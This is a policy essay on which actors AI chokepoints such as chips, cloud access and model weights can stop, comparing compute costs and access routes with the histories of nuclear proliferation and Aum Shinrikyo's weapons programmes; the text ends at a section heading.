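# Which actors AI chokepoints stop: individuals, criminal groups, firms and states

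## The inputs AI needs, the actors who want them, and what it means to stop one

An AI chokepoint is a scarce input or service that an actor needs to build or use an AI system and that few suppliers control. Advanced chips are the best-known example, and access to a model that runs on its developer's own servers is another. Governments and companies now use chokepoints to decide who gets the most capable AI. They restrict chip exports, set conditions on cloud computing and close user accounts. How well these measures work depends on whom they are meant to stop. A lone fraudster and a national weapons laboratory want different things from AI and try to get them in different ways, and the laboratory can spend perhaps a million times as much.

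### Why a copy is cheap and an original is not

Training produces a file of numbers called model weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. It fits on a drive from an ordinary electronics shop and takes a few hours to copy over a fast connection.

Making the file, by contrast, takes a great deal of computing, electricity and money. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and chips, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips, used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million.

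Running a model also takes computing power, because each answer requires fresh computation, and a mass service needs about as much as research and training do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that it used roughly half of its compute that year for research and development and half to serve around a billion users. A thief who copied a leading model could therefore use it for his own project but would lack the computing power to offer it to a continent.

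### Compute, expertise and data

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as the product of data, algorithms and computing power, which skilled people combine into a trained model. For the question of whom a barrier stops, algorithms belong with expertise, because a newcomer gets them by reading published papers or hiring someone who has already made them work. That leaves three inputs. Compute is processing power, which in practice means chips and the electricity and networking needed to use them. Expertise is the ability to choose a training recipe and keep thousands of chips working on it. Part of it is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn from colleagues and can't fully get from documents. Data is the text, code and other material that a model learns from, which increasingly includes the output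 of other models.

Grok 4 is some evidence that compute and data alone do not determine how capable a model is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not place it markedly above smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which suggests that the industry also thinks such improvements matter.

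The inputs can partly substitute for one another. The same essay considers whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying their rivals' methods or training on their rivals' outputs. Training on outputs looks most effective and might reduce the compute needed severalfold. The essay concludes that all three together would probably save less than tenfold, but presents this as a weak guess based on limited evidence.

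Of the three inputs, compute is the easiest for a government to control, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons. It is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a big building that uses a lot of power. It is excludable because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas people can share data, algorithms and finished models without losing them. It is quantifiable because regulators can count chips and operations. Finally, its supply is concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines TSMC depends on. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies holding about 71% of the world's AI compute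 at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

Compute has these properties only in bulk. Eight chips in a rented office are neither conspicuous nor rare, and Sastry and colleagues advise leaving small-scale computing out of any controls. The limits they list for their approach include better algorithms and hardware, narrow models that are dangerous without much compute, and the incentive that controls create to smuggle or evade. Kembery (2024) builds a Cambridge master's thesis, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, around those limits. Most AI policy assumes what Kembery calls "Big Compute", a world where capable models are expensive, so their makers are few and visible. Small models, openly released weights and cheap modification of existing models each weaken that assumption, especially for the actors with the least money.

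### Five routes to a capability

Someone who wants an AI system, for example to find flaws in software, does not need to train one. There are five ways to obtain an AI capability, and the barriers to each are largely different.

Training a model from scratch takes all three inputs at once. It is the route on which a shortage of chips bites hardest.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, so someone else has already paid for most of the training. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of output from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, can be enough to pass its skills on to another model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so training a model of 32 billion weights on that much text would take around 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly $1,000 of rented chip time. The fine-tuner mainly needs weights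 to start from, suitable examples and some skill.

An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, removes even that work. The user still depends on a developer's decision to release it and must find hardware to run it, which for the largest models means a server rather than a home computer. The user must also accept performance behind the frontier, though Epoch AI finds that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card take only about a year or less to match a given level of frontier performance.

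Users reach a hosted model over the internet, while the developer keeps the weights. Renting access takes an account and a means of payment, but no chips and very little expertise. The user also needs permission from the company and from the government whose laws it must follow, and either can withdraw that permission overnight. The company can also monitor what the user does.

The last route is to take a model without the owner's consent. One way is distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. It requires a very large number of answers from the original and enough compute to train the copy. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models in this way (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Another way is to steal the weights, which requires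 a break-in or an insider. The obstacle to this theft is computer security, and access to chips matters only when the thief wants to run the stolen model.

### The actors

The actors who might try these routes differ most obviously in money, but also in staff, time and legal cover, which is the freedom to buy, hire and operate in the open. The sums below are order-of-magnitude estimates of what a typical member of each class could spend on AI.

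| Actor | Money | Staff | Time | Legal cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10,000 | One person | Months | None beyond a citizen's ordinary rights |
| Criminal or terrorist group | $1 million, rarely far more | A few to dozens, whom it recruits in secret | Until the police or the money intervenes | None; must hide purchases and purpose |
| Mid-sized firm | $100 million | Hundreds | Years, while investors stay | Full, within export rules and licences |
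| Smaller state | $100 million to a few billion | Universities and national laboratories | Years | Makes its own law at home; depends on suppliers abroad |
| Major state | $10 billion and more | Thousands | Decades | Makes its own law; has intelligence services and domestic industry |

The figure for firms has some basis in published accounts. Denain and Wu report that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on compute for research and development over a year. Some actors don't fit neatly into one class. A billionaire has far more money than other individuals, and a hacking group sheltered by a security service has that service's legal cover, so it counts with the state. The leading AI companies fall outside these classes. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and such companies matter here mostly as suppliers whose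 permission everyone else needs.

Legal cover deserves more weight than it usually gets. A criminal group with $10 million could afford to lease hundreds of H100s for a year, but it would have to sign a contract with a cloud company that wants to know who its customers are.

### What a budget buys

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion of these a second in the number format common in training. No training run keeps every chip busy all the time. At 40% of the peak, one chip performs 989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. If the chip costs $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

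| Budget | H100-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5,000 | 7 × 10²¹ | 2 or 3 |
| $1 million | 500,000 | 7 × 10²³ | 230 |
| $100 million | 50 million | 7 × 10²⁵ | 23,000 |
| $10 billion | 5 billion | 7 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 million |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. On these assumptions, that is about $30 million of chip time, which the mid-sized firm could afford but which is thirty times the criminal group's budget and three thousand times the individual's. Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or $700 million of chip time. Epoch's own estimate is lower, at $490 million, because its count of chip-hours implies that each chip performed about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, well above what the 40% assumption gives. Both figures are based on vague public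 statements by xAI.

Two dollars an hour is now a low price for an H100. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites market data in which the hourly rent rose from just under $2 in January to close to $3 by August. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stands at $2.82. At $3, every budget in the table buys a third less compute. The 40% utilisation may also be generous, since Denain and Wu assume between 15% and 35% for the main part of training. With the higher price and the lowest utilisation, each budget would buy a quarter of the compute shown. That error is small for this comparison, because most rows differ from their neighbours by a factor of a hundred.

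Scarcity is harder to include in the calculation. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that on-demand rental capacity was sold out across all chip types in early 2026, so a customer without a contract could be turned away even if they had the money. At the scale of the bottom row, the limit is how many chips exist and who will sell them, because a 90-day run on $10 billion would occupy 2.3 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

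The sum also covers only a single run that works the first time. Developers usually go through failed runs and many experiments before that. Denain and Wu show that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. At those shares, the $30 million for a project on the scale of GPT-4 would grow to between about $130 million and $310 million. Staff and data would add to the cost. Chips and computing time account for only 54% to 62% of all spending across the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. A latecomer might skip some experiments by learning from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

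### Four things a barrier can do

A barrier can exclude an actor, delay it, tax it or leave it untouched. An excluded actor cannot proceed at all, while a taxed one gets the same thing but spends more money or effort. The effect depends on the actor, the capability it wants and the route it takes. For example, the cost of compute excludes an individual from training a model equal to GPT-4, but leaves the same person untouched when they rent a better model for a monthly fee.

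Exclusion also tends to become only a delay as training requires less compute. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 13 months. At that pace, a thirtyfold gap in compute closes in about three and a half years. A group with $1 million that could not have trained GPT-4 in 2023 could in theory train an equivalent model around now, provided it had people who knew the newer methods. The frontier has also advanced in that time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete that many every month. An actor can therefore be permanently excluded from the frontier and still reach any fixed level of capability a few years late. Which of the two matters depends on whether the harm in question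 requires the best model in the world or only a good enough one.

These terms let us test the common intuition that physical chokepoints deter small actors and leave state programmes largely untouched. The cost calculations support the first half for training, which is far too expensive for individuals and most criminal groups. They don't support it for the other four routes, which need far less compute or none. The second half looks plausible if money is the only constraint, because a major state can pay for almost any training run. But paying more does not ensure that TSMC will make more chips or that a foreign government will license their export. The intuition could therefore be wrong about both groups, because small actors could gain access through downloads and user accounts, while states could run short of hardware they can easily afford.

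## Nuclear weapons: ten states and no non-state group

Nuclear weapons are the standard example used to support the intuition that physical barriers stop small actors but not states. Ten states have built them since 1945. No terrorist group, criminal organisation or company has built one, although at least two terrorist groups looked into it.

The count of ten leaves out states that tried to build nuclear weapons but failed or stopped. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* finds that some 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The table lists those ten, with Iraq and Libya as examples of the seven that failed or stopped. Most of the dates come from *Proliferation, Nuclear*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Military Science. Israel has never declared an arsenal, and its date, 1967, is when the history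 site Bunk says it crossed the nuclear threshold.

| State | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | First test |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | First test |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | First test |
| France | 1960 | First test |
| China | 1964 | First test |
| Israel | 1967 | Undeclared weapons |
| India | 1974 | First test |
| South Africa | 1980s | Small arsenal, since dismantled |
| Pakistan | 1998 | First test |
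| North Korea | 2006 | First test |
| Iraq | 1991 | Programme ended with the Gulf War, no weapon |
| Libya | 2003 | Government gave up the programme, no weapon |

### State programmes and supplier controls

States that started early did much better than those that started later, even though the physics and much of the equipment had become easier to obtain. Hymans (2012) reports in *Botching the Bomb* that all seven programmes launched before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten launched later, only three had produced a bomb when Hymans wrote, and those three took about 17 years. Six had failed, and the outcome of Iran's was still open.

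Hymans argues that the slowdown began too early for supplier controls to explain it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, and supplier states restrict what they export. But he says the treaty became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, when suppliers lengthened their control lists and began to enforce them. By then the slowdown was at least 20 years old. Bunk likewise describes the early treaty as "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out at first, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

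Hymans thinks that management explains most of the slowdown. A weapons project needs hundreds of scientists and technicians who share problems and admit mistakes, which they do when their superiors respect their professional judgement. Most of the later programmes were in states whose rulers managed by threat and reward. Wealth does not explain the results well, since China built a bomb while it was poor and recovering from famine, and oil-rich Iraq and Libya spent for decades and failed. The argument's weakness is that institutional quality is hard to measure, as Hymans concedes, and anyone who already knows that a programme failed will tend to find bad management in it. The individual cases help to separate the two explanations.

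In the mid-1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a contractor to the European enrichment industry, took designs for centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) home to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from Western firms while export controls were loose. Those controls made the purchases more roundabout and expensive, and may have delayed Pakistan by some years, but they did not stop it.

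Khan then sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Governments have also helped one another. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, compiled a dataset of such sensitive assistance and treats it as one way the weapons spread. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, describes a market of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", meaning powers that try to block sales. On this view, a control holds as long as the strongest powers can keep suppliers from competing for customers. Gheorghe warned that the conditions for this may be eroding.

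Libya bought everything Khan offered. According to a 2005 US government report that Hymans cites, it could not assemble the items and make them work. When Muammar al-Qaddafi abandoned the project in 2003, international inspectors found much of the merchandise still in its packing crates. Supplier controls had done little to stop Libya from buying the goods, but it lacked people who could use them.

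Iraq had more skilled people but used them badly. Its dedicated weapons project began after Israel bombed the half-built Osiraq reactor in 1981, and for some years it made progress. Then Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over and made teams compete and repeat one another's work. In 1987 Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one out of fear, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. By the Gulf War of 1991, after ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

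Controls played some part in Iraq's failure. According to a 2013 Carnegie Endowment commentary, Kamel switched enrichment methods and turned to black-market suppliers to make up the lost time, which exposed the programme to foreign scrutiny. Buying from smugglers also costs more. But after the war inspectors found large, well-equipped secret facilities, and Hymans judges that a motivated professional team could have built a bomb with that equipment in a couple of years. Iraq also held some highly enriched uranium that it had bought legally as reactor fuel in the late 1970s. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash effort to turn this fuel into a weapon, but the effort had stalled before the war ended.

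North Korea fits Hymans's account less well. US intelligence believed in the 1990s that it already had one or two bombs. Its first test, in 2006, fizzled, and its second also fell short. Hymans took this as further evidence that badly run programmes can fail even at the supposedly easy steps. But in 2017 North Korea tested a far more powerful weapon, and one estimate put its stockpile at 60 in 2025. It had made plutonium at home, bought from Khan and left the treaty in 2003. Although it took decades, a poor dictatorship under sanctions succeeded with as coercive a management culture as any.

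The idea that barriers don't stop states is therefore too simple. Seven of 17 state programmes ended without a bomb or had yet to produce one in 2012, which is a high failure rate. Controls hindered Pakistan and Iraq and probably delayed North Korea, but it is difficult to name a determined state that they stopped without war, diplomacy or the state's own incompetence also contributing.

### Why the material matters more than the design

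Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Usable quantities don't occur in nature. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, quote a US Defense Department estimate that producing this material is 90 percent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon, and more than 90 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, went on it. They consider it virtually inconceivable that a terrorist group could produce its own. Production needs an industrial plant that runs for a long time without anyone shutting it down. Iraq hid most of its facilities from outsiders, but it did so on territory it governed.

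The best evidence that design is the easier part comes from an experiment that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California ran from 1964 to 1967. Officials worried about the "Nth country", whichever state might next acquire the bomb, and Livermore wanted to know whether it could design one without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US government records, has released documents describing the laboratory's method.

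Livermore gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had designed a weapon. They could read only unclassified literature but could use the laboratory's computers. A committee oversaw them and communicated only in writing, so that experts' reactions could not reveal that they were on the right track. They chose the harder of the two known bomb types, partly because it was the more interesting problem. After about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to follow. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

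Nobody built the device, so the result is experts' judgement of a paper design. Two Livermore reviewers wrote a critique of it, and the Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the designers' confidence, but government censors have removed most of the substance. Frank did not think that just any three physicists would have managed it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. He also doubted that stolen blueprints would transfer much understanding. The experiment did not test the tacit knowledge of explosives, electronics and metalwork that a working weapon requires.

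The experiment also produced a cost estimate for making plutonium, a step its designers could skip. A facility to make enough for a modest arsenal would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. American consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since then, so the plant would cost perhaps $600 million today, assuming that everything worked. A smaller state could afford that, but a terrorist group with $1 million could pay for less than a hundredth of it.

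### What Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was the richer of the two groups that took an interest in nuclear weapons. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where members looked for uranium ore. It also courted Russian scientists with donations to their institutes and gained a follower at the Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research centre. Turning ore into fissile material is very difficult, and nothing suggests that Aum had the means to do it. The group put most of its effort into chemical and biological weapons, and police raids after the subway attack ended its weapons work.

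Al-Qaeda's record is more disputed. Popular Science's *Can Terrorists Build the Bomb?* (2005) repeats an allegation that Osama bin Laden offered $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s and was scammed. In August 2001 he met two Pakistani nuclear scientists, and later that year searchers found crude sketches of nuclear weapons in Afghan training camps. John Mueller, an American political scientist and the best-known sceptic about nuclear terrorism, gives these episodes little weight in a chapter for the Cato Institute. The Sudan story seems to come from a defector who had stolen $110,000 from al-Qaeda, and two men with direct knowledge of the group's dealings there denied that the purchase happened. The Pakistani scientists did not know how to build a bomb.

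Al-Qaeda's spending supports Mueller's reading. Files on a captured computer show that the group earmarked only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, apparently for crude chemical work and perhaps some biological work. Aum seems to have spent $30 million on its nerve gas alone. American experts who examined what al-Qaeda left behind in Afghanistan found no fissile material and only a document about openly available concepts. David Albright, a physicist who takes the evidence more seriously than Mueller does, thinks the 2001 invasion stopped a real effort at an early stage. Bunn and Wier, who worry a good deal about nuclear terrorism, agree that neither group had assembled what it needed.

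### Rival explanations for the missing bomb

Two half-hearted attempts are weak evidence about how well a barrier works. If ten well-funded groups had tried for years and failed, the difficulty of getting fissile material would probably be the reason. But the absence of a non-state bomb has several possible explanations, and published estimates of the annual probability of a nuclear terrorist attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two.

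Nobody in this debate thinks a terrorist group could enrich its own uranium. A group in hiding can't run an industrial plant for years. Al-Qaeda had a fairly safe base in Afghanistan for part of the 1990s, but it lacked the industry and the staff. The disagreement is about groups that steal or buy material a state has already made.

Bunn and Wier consider it a serious danger that terrorists could build a bomb from stolen material. When they wrote, the world's fissile material was spread over hundreds of buildings in more than forty countries, under security that ranged from excellent to appalling. States had confirmed 18 seizures of stolen material, and nobody knows how many thefts went unnoticed. Bunn and Wier argue that sceptics confuse making fissile material with making a bomb from it. Iraq struggled to make the material, so its failure shows little about a group that already has some.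 They add that terrorists don't need a weapon as safe and reliable as an air force would demand. Looking back on the Livermore experiment after the attacks of September 2001, Selden also believed that a technically capable group with a lot of resources could build a bomb.

Mueller replies that the known thefts of highly enriched uranium add up to less than 16 pounds, far short of what a crude bomb requires. None of the thieves had a buyer lined up, and police caught nearly all of them while they were looking for one. He also quotes two physicists at a Swiss government laboratory, who concluded that a group without a state behind it could hardly build the device, and a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos, who called the idea far-fetched. In his 2009 book *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller calls the likelihood of success "vanishingly small". Bunn and Wier seem to have the stronger argument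 on the narrow question of Iraq. Experts disagree about whether a group with stolen material could build a bomb, and no one has tested this.

Michael Levi, who wrote the 2007 book *On Nuclear Terrorism*, takes a position between the two. His central argument, set out in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, a summary of a talk he gave, is that plotters must succeed at every stage, from getting the material to moving it across borders and setting off the device, while defenders need to stop them at only one. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot has six stages and the plotters have a 90 percent chance of success at each. Their overall chance is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. If better policing and border checks lower the chance at each stage to 80 percent, the overall chance falls to 26 percent. Several imperfect defences can therefore add up to a good one, provided the stages are independent and the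 group can't try again.

A chain of this kind is also hard to organise. The group has to recruit specialists, bribe insiders, pay smugglers and keep everyone loyal and quiet for months or years. Hymans shows that states with ministries and budgets failed at projects of comparable complexity, though those projects included making the material. A secret group can't advertise for staff, and it will struggle to tell a real nuclear expert from a swindler. Even Juan Perón, who had the Argentine state's resources, put a fraud in charge of his nuclear programme.

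Weak demand may explain as much as any of this. Potter's *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of Levi's book, cites research finding that terrorist organisations are often tactically conservative. Their members may be willing to die, but not in a futile operation, so a high risk of failure can deter them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists' Nuclear Capabilities*, all but the most sophisticated terrorists are likely to find conventional weapons more viable. A memo on an al-Qaeda laptop, quoted by Mueller, advised members to "make use of that which is available". But demand also depends on the barrier. A group that spends a few thousand dollars and gives up because the task looks too hard has been deterred by the barrier, though it leaves almost no trace in the record.

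The remaining shortcut is a gift from a friendly government. Bunn and Mueller, who disagree about much else, both think this unlikely. Investigators can often trace nuclear material to its source even after an explosion, so a government whose material destroyed a city would have to expect retaliation. It would also lose control over the target, and the group might attack the government's own territory. These risks explain why no government has made such a gift, but they do little to explain why nobody has stolen enough material, because theft doesn't require the government's consent.

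Together, the explanations suggest that the cost of making fissile material keeps non-state groups from producing it, and that its owners' caution prevents most other ways of getting it. The remaining factors make any group that still tries less likely to succeed. There have been too few attempts to determine how much each factor contributes.

### How far the comparison reaches for AI

The nuclear explanations based on scarce inputs, territory and organisation all seem to apply to training a frontier model. Training and enrichment both need a large plant, equipment from a few suppliers and a team that works well together, and a group without territory, time or legal cover can manage neither. A badly managed state could buy the chips and still fail, much as Libya failed with its centrifuges. Controls on chip exports, like those on nuclear equipment, depend on whether the main suppliers keep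 cooperating.

They apply much less to what happens after training. Fissile material is scarce even for the states that make it, so a state that hands over enough for one bomb has that much less, and the recipient can't produce more. A developer that shares model weights still has them, and the recipient can copy them again. Ten states have or have had nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group has got a bomb from any of them, because each state kept its material. If ten developers train a model with some dangerous skill and nine of them guard it, the tenth can still supply everyone who has the hardware to run it. No one can collect the copies afterwards, whereas South Africa could dismantle its weapons.

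The gap between knowledge and material is also narrower for AI. Livermore's physicists had a weapon design but no plutonium, and Libya had centrifuges but no one to assemble them. A file of model weights contains the results of both the expensive computation and much of the developers' skill. Someone who downloads it still has to get it running, but that is far easier than assembling a centrifuge plant. If they want to build a physical weapon, the model can help only with the parts that depend on knowledge, and the material obstacles remain. Fraud and hacking may involve few material obstacles.

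Levi's calculation changes as well, because it assumes that failure makes it hard to try again. A nuclear plotter who fails at the fourth stage loses the material, the money and probably his freedom, while a fraudster whose message fails can send another. If each attempt has a 26 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Defences with many imperfect layers still help against long, expensive and visible projects, but they do less against crimes that someone can easily repeat.

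Fear of being traced restrains AI suppliers less than nuclear ones. A government that gave away a bomb would hide its role, whereas a developer that publishes model weights does so under its own name, usually for commercial or scientific reasons. If a stranger misuses the weights, the developer has little reason to expect the retaliation that such a government would face. The developer of a hosted model has more reason for caution, because it can notice misuse and stop it.

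Lack of demand is probably the explanation that applies least well to AI. Conservative groups avoid nuclear weapons because these weapons are difficult and unreliable, but the same preference for tools that work would lead them to use a model that translates, writes code and answers questions. That preference might still keep them from using AI for the most ambitious attacks. A group that has rejected nuclear weapons in favour of guns and ordinary explosives may ask a chatbot for help planning a shooting but not for help building a nuclear weapon.

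## Aum Shinrikyo: money without practical knowledge

The Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo had a fortune, land, laboratories and trained scientists, most of which secret groups usually lack. From 1990 to 1995 it tried on and off to kill large numbers of people with biological and chemical weapons. Its chemical programme killed about 20 people, while its biological programme appears to have harmed nobody. Because Aum had enough money and equipment, it is the usual example of a group that failed because it lacked practical skill.

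### What the group had

Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist and yoga teacher, started Aum in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its Japanese membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 by 1995. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations from seven months after the Tokyo attack, puts worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, most of it in Russia. It also cites Japanese government estimates that Aum's assets exceeded 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. Members signed over their homes and savings. The group also ran noodle shops and a computer retailer, sold Asahara's bath water at $20 a bottle, and collected $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving town.

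Aum was about a thousand times richer than a typical terrorist group, which might have $1 million to spend. It also had unusually strong legal protection as a religious corporation under Japanese law, which let it buy land and run companies openly.

Aum copied the structure of the Japanese government, with ministries including defence, health and science. The science ministry reportedly had over 300 members. Recruits included a physicist from Osaka University, a cardiac specialist and Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum's research facilities were better than his university's.

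### Two programmes with different results

Much of what outsiders know about the group's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. He and his colleagues interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the group. Their account still has gaps, and the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) notes that nobody has produced a comprehensive one.

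Asahara ordered the first biological weapon in 1990, after Aum had spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Members produced large volumes of material and sprayed it from trucks near naval bases, an airport and the parliament. No one seems to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of disease. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* cites a newspaper investigation that counted at least nine biological attacks, all of which failed. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

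Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had an organism capable of doing harm. It had avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that police could trace a purchase, so its money did not remove this material obstacle. Bleek also thinks that even with a dangerous organism, Aum would probably have struggled to grow it, protect its own members and spread it.

Seiichi Endo, who headed the biological work, had trained with viruses, but the programme relied on bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of his CNAS study, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news item on the think tank's site.

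Aum had more success with chemistry. Danzig thinks a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, and Aum had one in Tsuchiya. It could also buy what it needed on the open market. In 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, targeting judges hearing a commercial dispute. The wind shifted and the judges survived, but eight people died in a nearby apartment building.

Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, counts 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, nearly 1,000 of whom needed hospital care. Fox News' *Study*, a report on Danzig's findings, gives 13 dead and more than 6,000 injured. The attack terrified the country, but Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, judges that it probably killed fewer people than a conventional bombing would have. By the group's own standards, this was a poor result for a nerve-gas programme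 that seems to have cost $30 million.

Danzig and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum's biologists had years and still failed, so the rule must assume a fair degree of competence.

### Knowledge that stays in people

Endo lacked tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* follows the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie in defining this as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, unlike explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy.

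MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) based their argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* on the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections. They retold in The Independent how the physicist Eugene Wigner, who expected the bomb to be easy to design, advised Edward Teller against joining the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

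MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A state that wanted them again could still read the documents, but it would have to rediscover much of the skill. In the Livermore experiment of the 1960s, young physicists designed a bomb from open literature, but this doesn't refute the conclusion because they never had to build one.

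Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) makes a similar case about biological weapons. She argues that developing them is slow and expensive, and rarely delivers what sponsors expect, however much they invest. In a review of the book, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, the infectious-disease physician Amesh Adalja (2015) lists its cases as the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and Aum's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley subtitles her chapter on the American programme "Scientific Progress, Operational Failure" and her chapter on the Soviet one "Failed Integration".

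States therefore faced the same barrier as Aum, but they had longer to work on it. The American biological weapons programme ran from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969, and the Soviet one lasted into the early 1990s. In that time experienced staff can train their successors, and a team whose experiment fails can work out why and repeat it. North Korea, for example, could keep working on nuclear weapons for 11 years after its first test failed. Michael Aaron Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a state that wants a nuclear weapon also needs, among other things, fissile material, physicists, institutions that can manage a large construction project, and a site for testing.

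Aum could not work steadily on its weapons. In autumn 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume the biological work until 1992. Danzig and colleagues call the police "remarkably lax", yet found that occasional police action made the group suspend its weapons programmes several times. Within 48 hours of the subway attack, police were raiding Aum's premises across Japan.

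### How much one cult can prove

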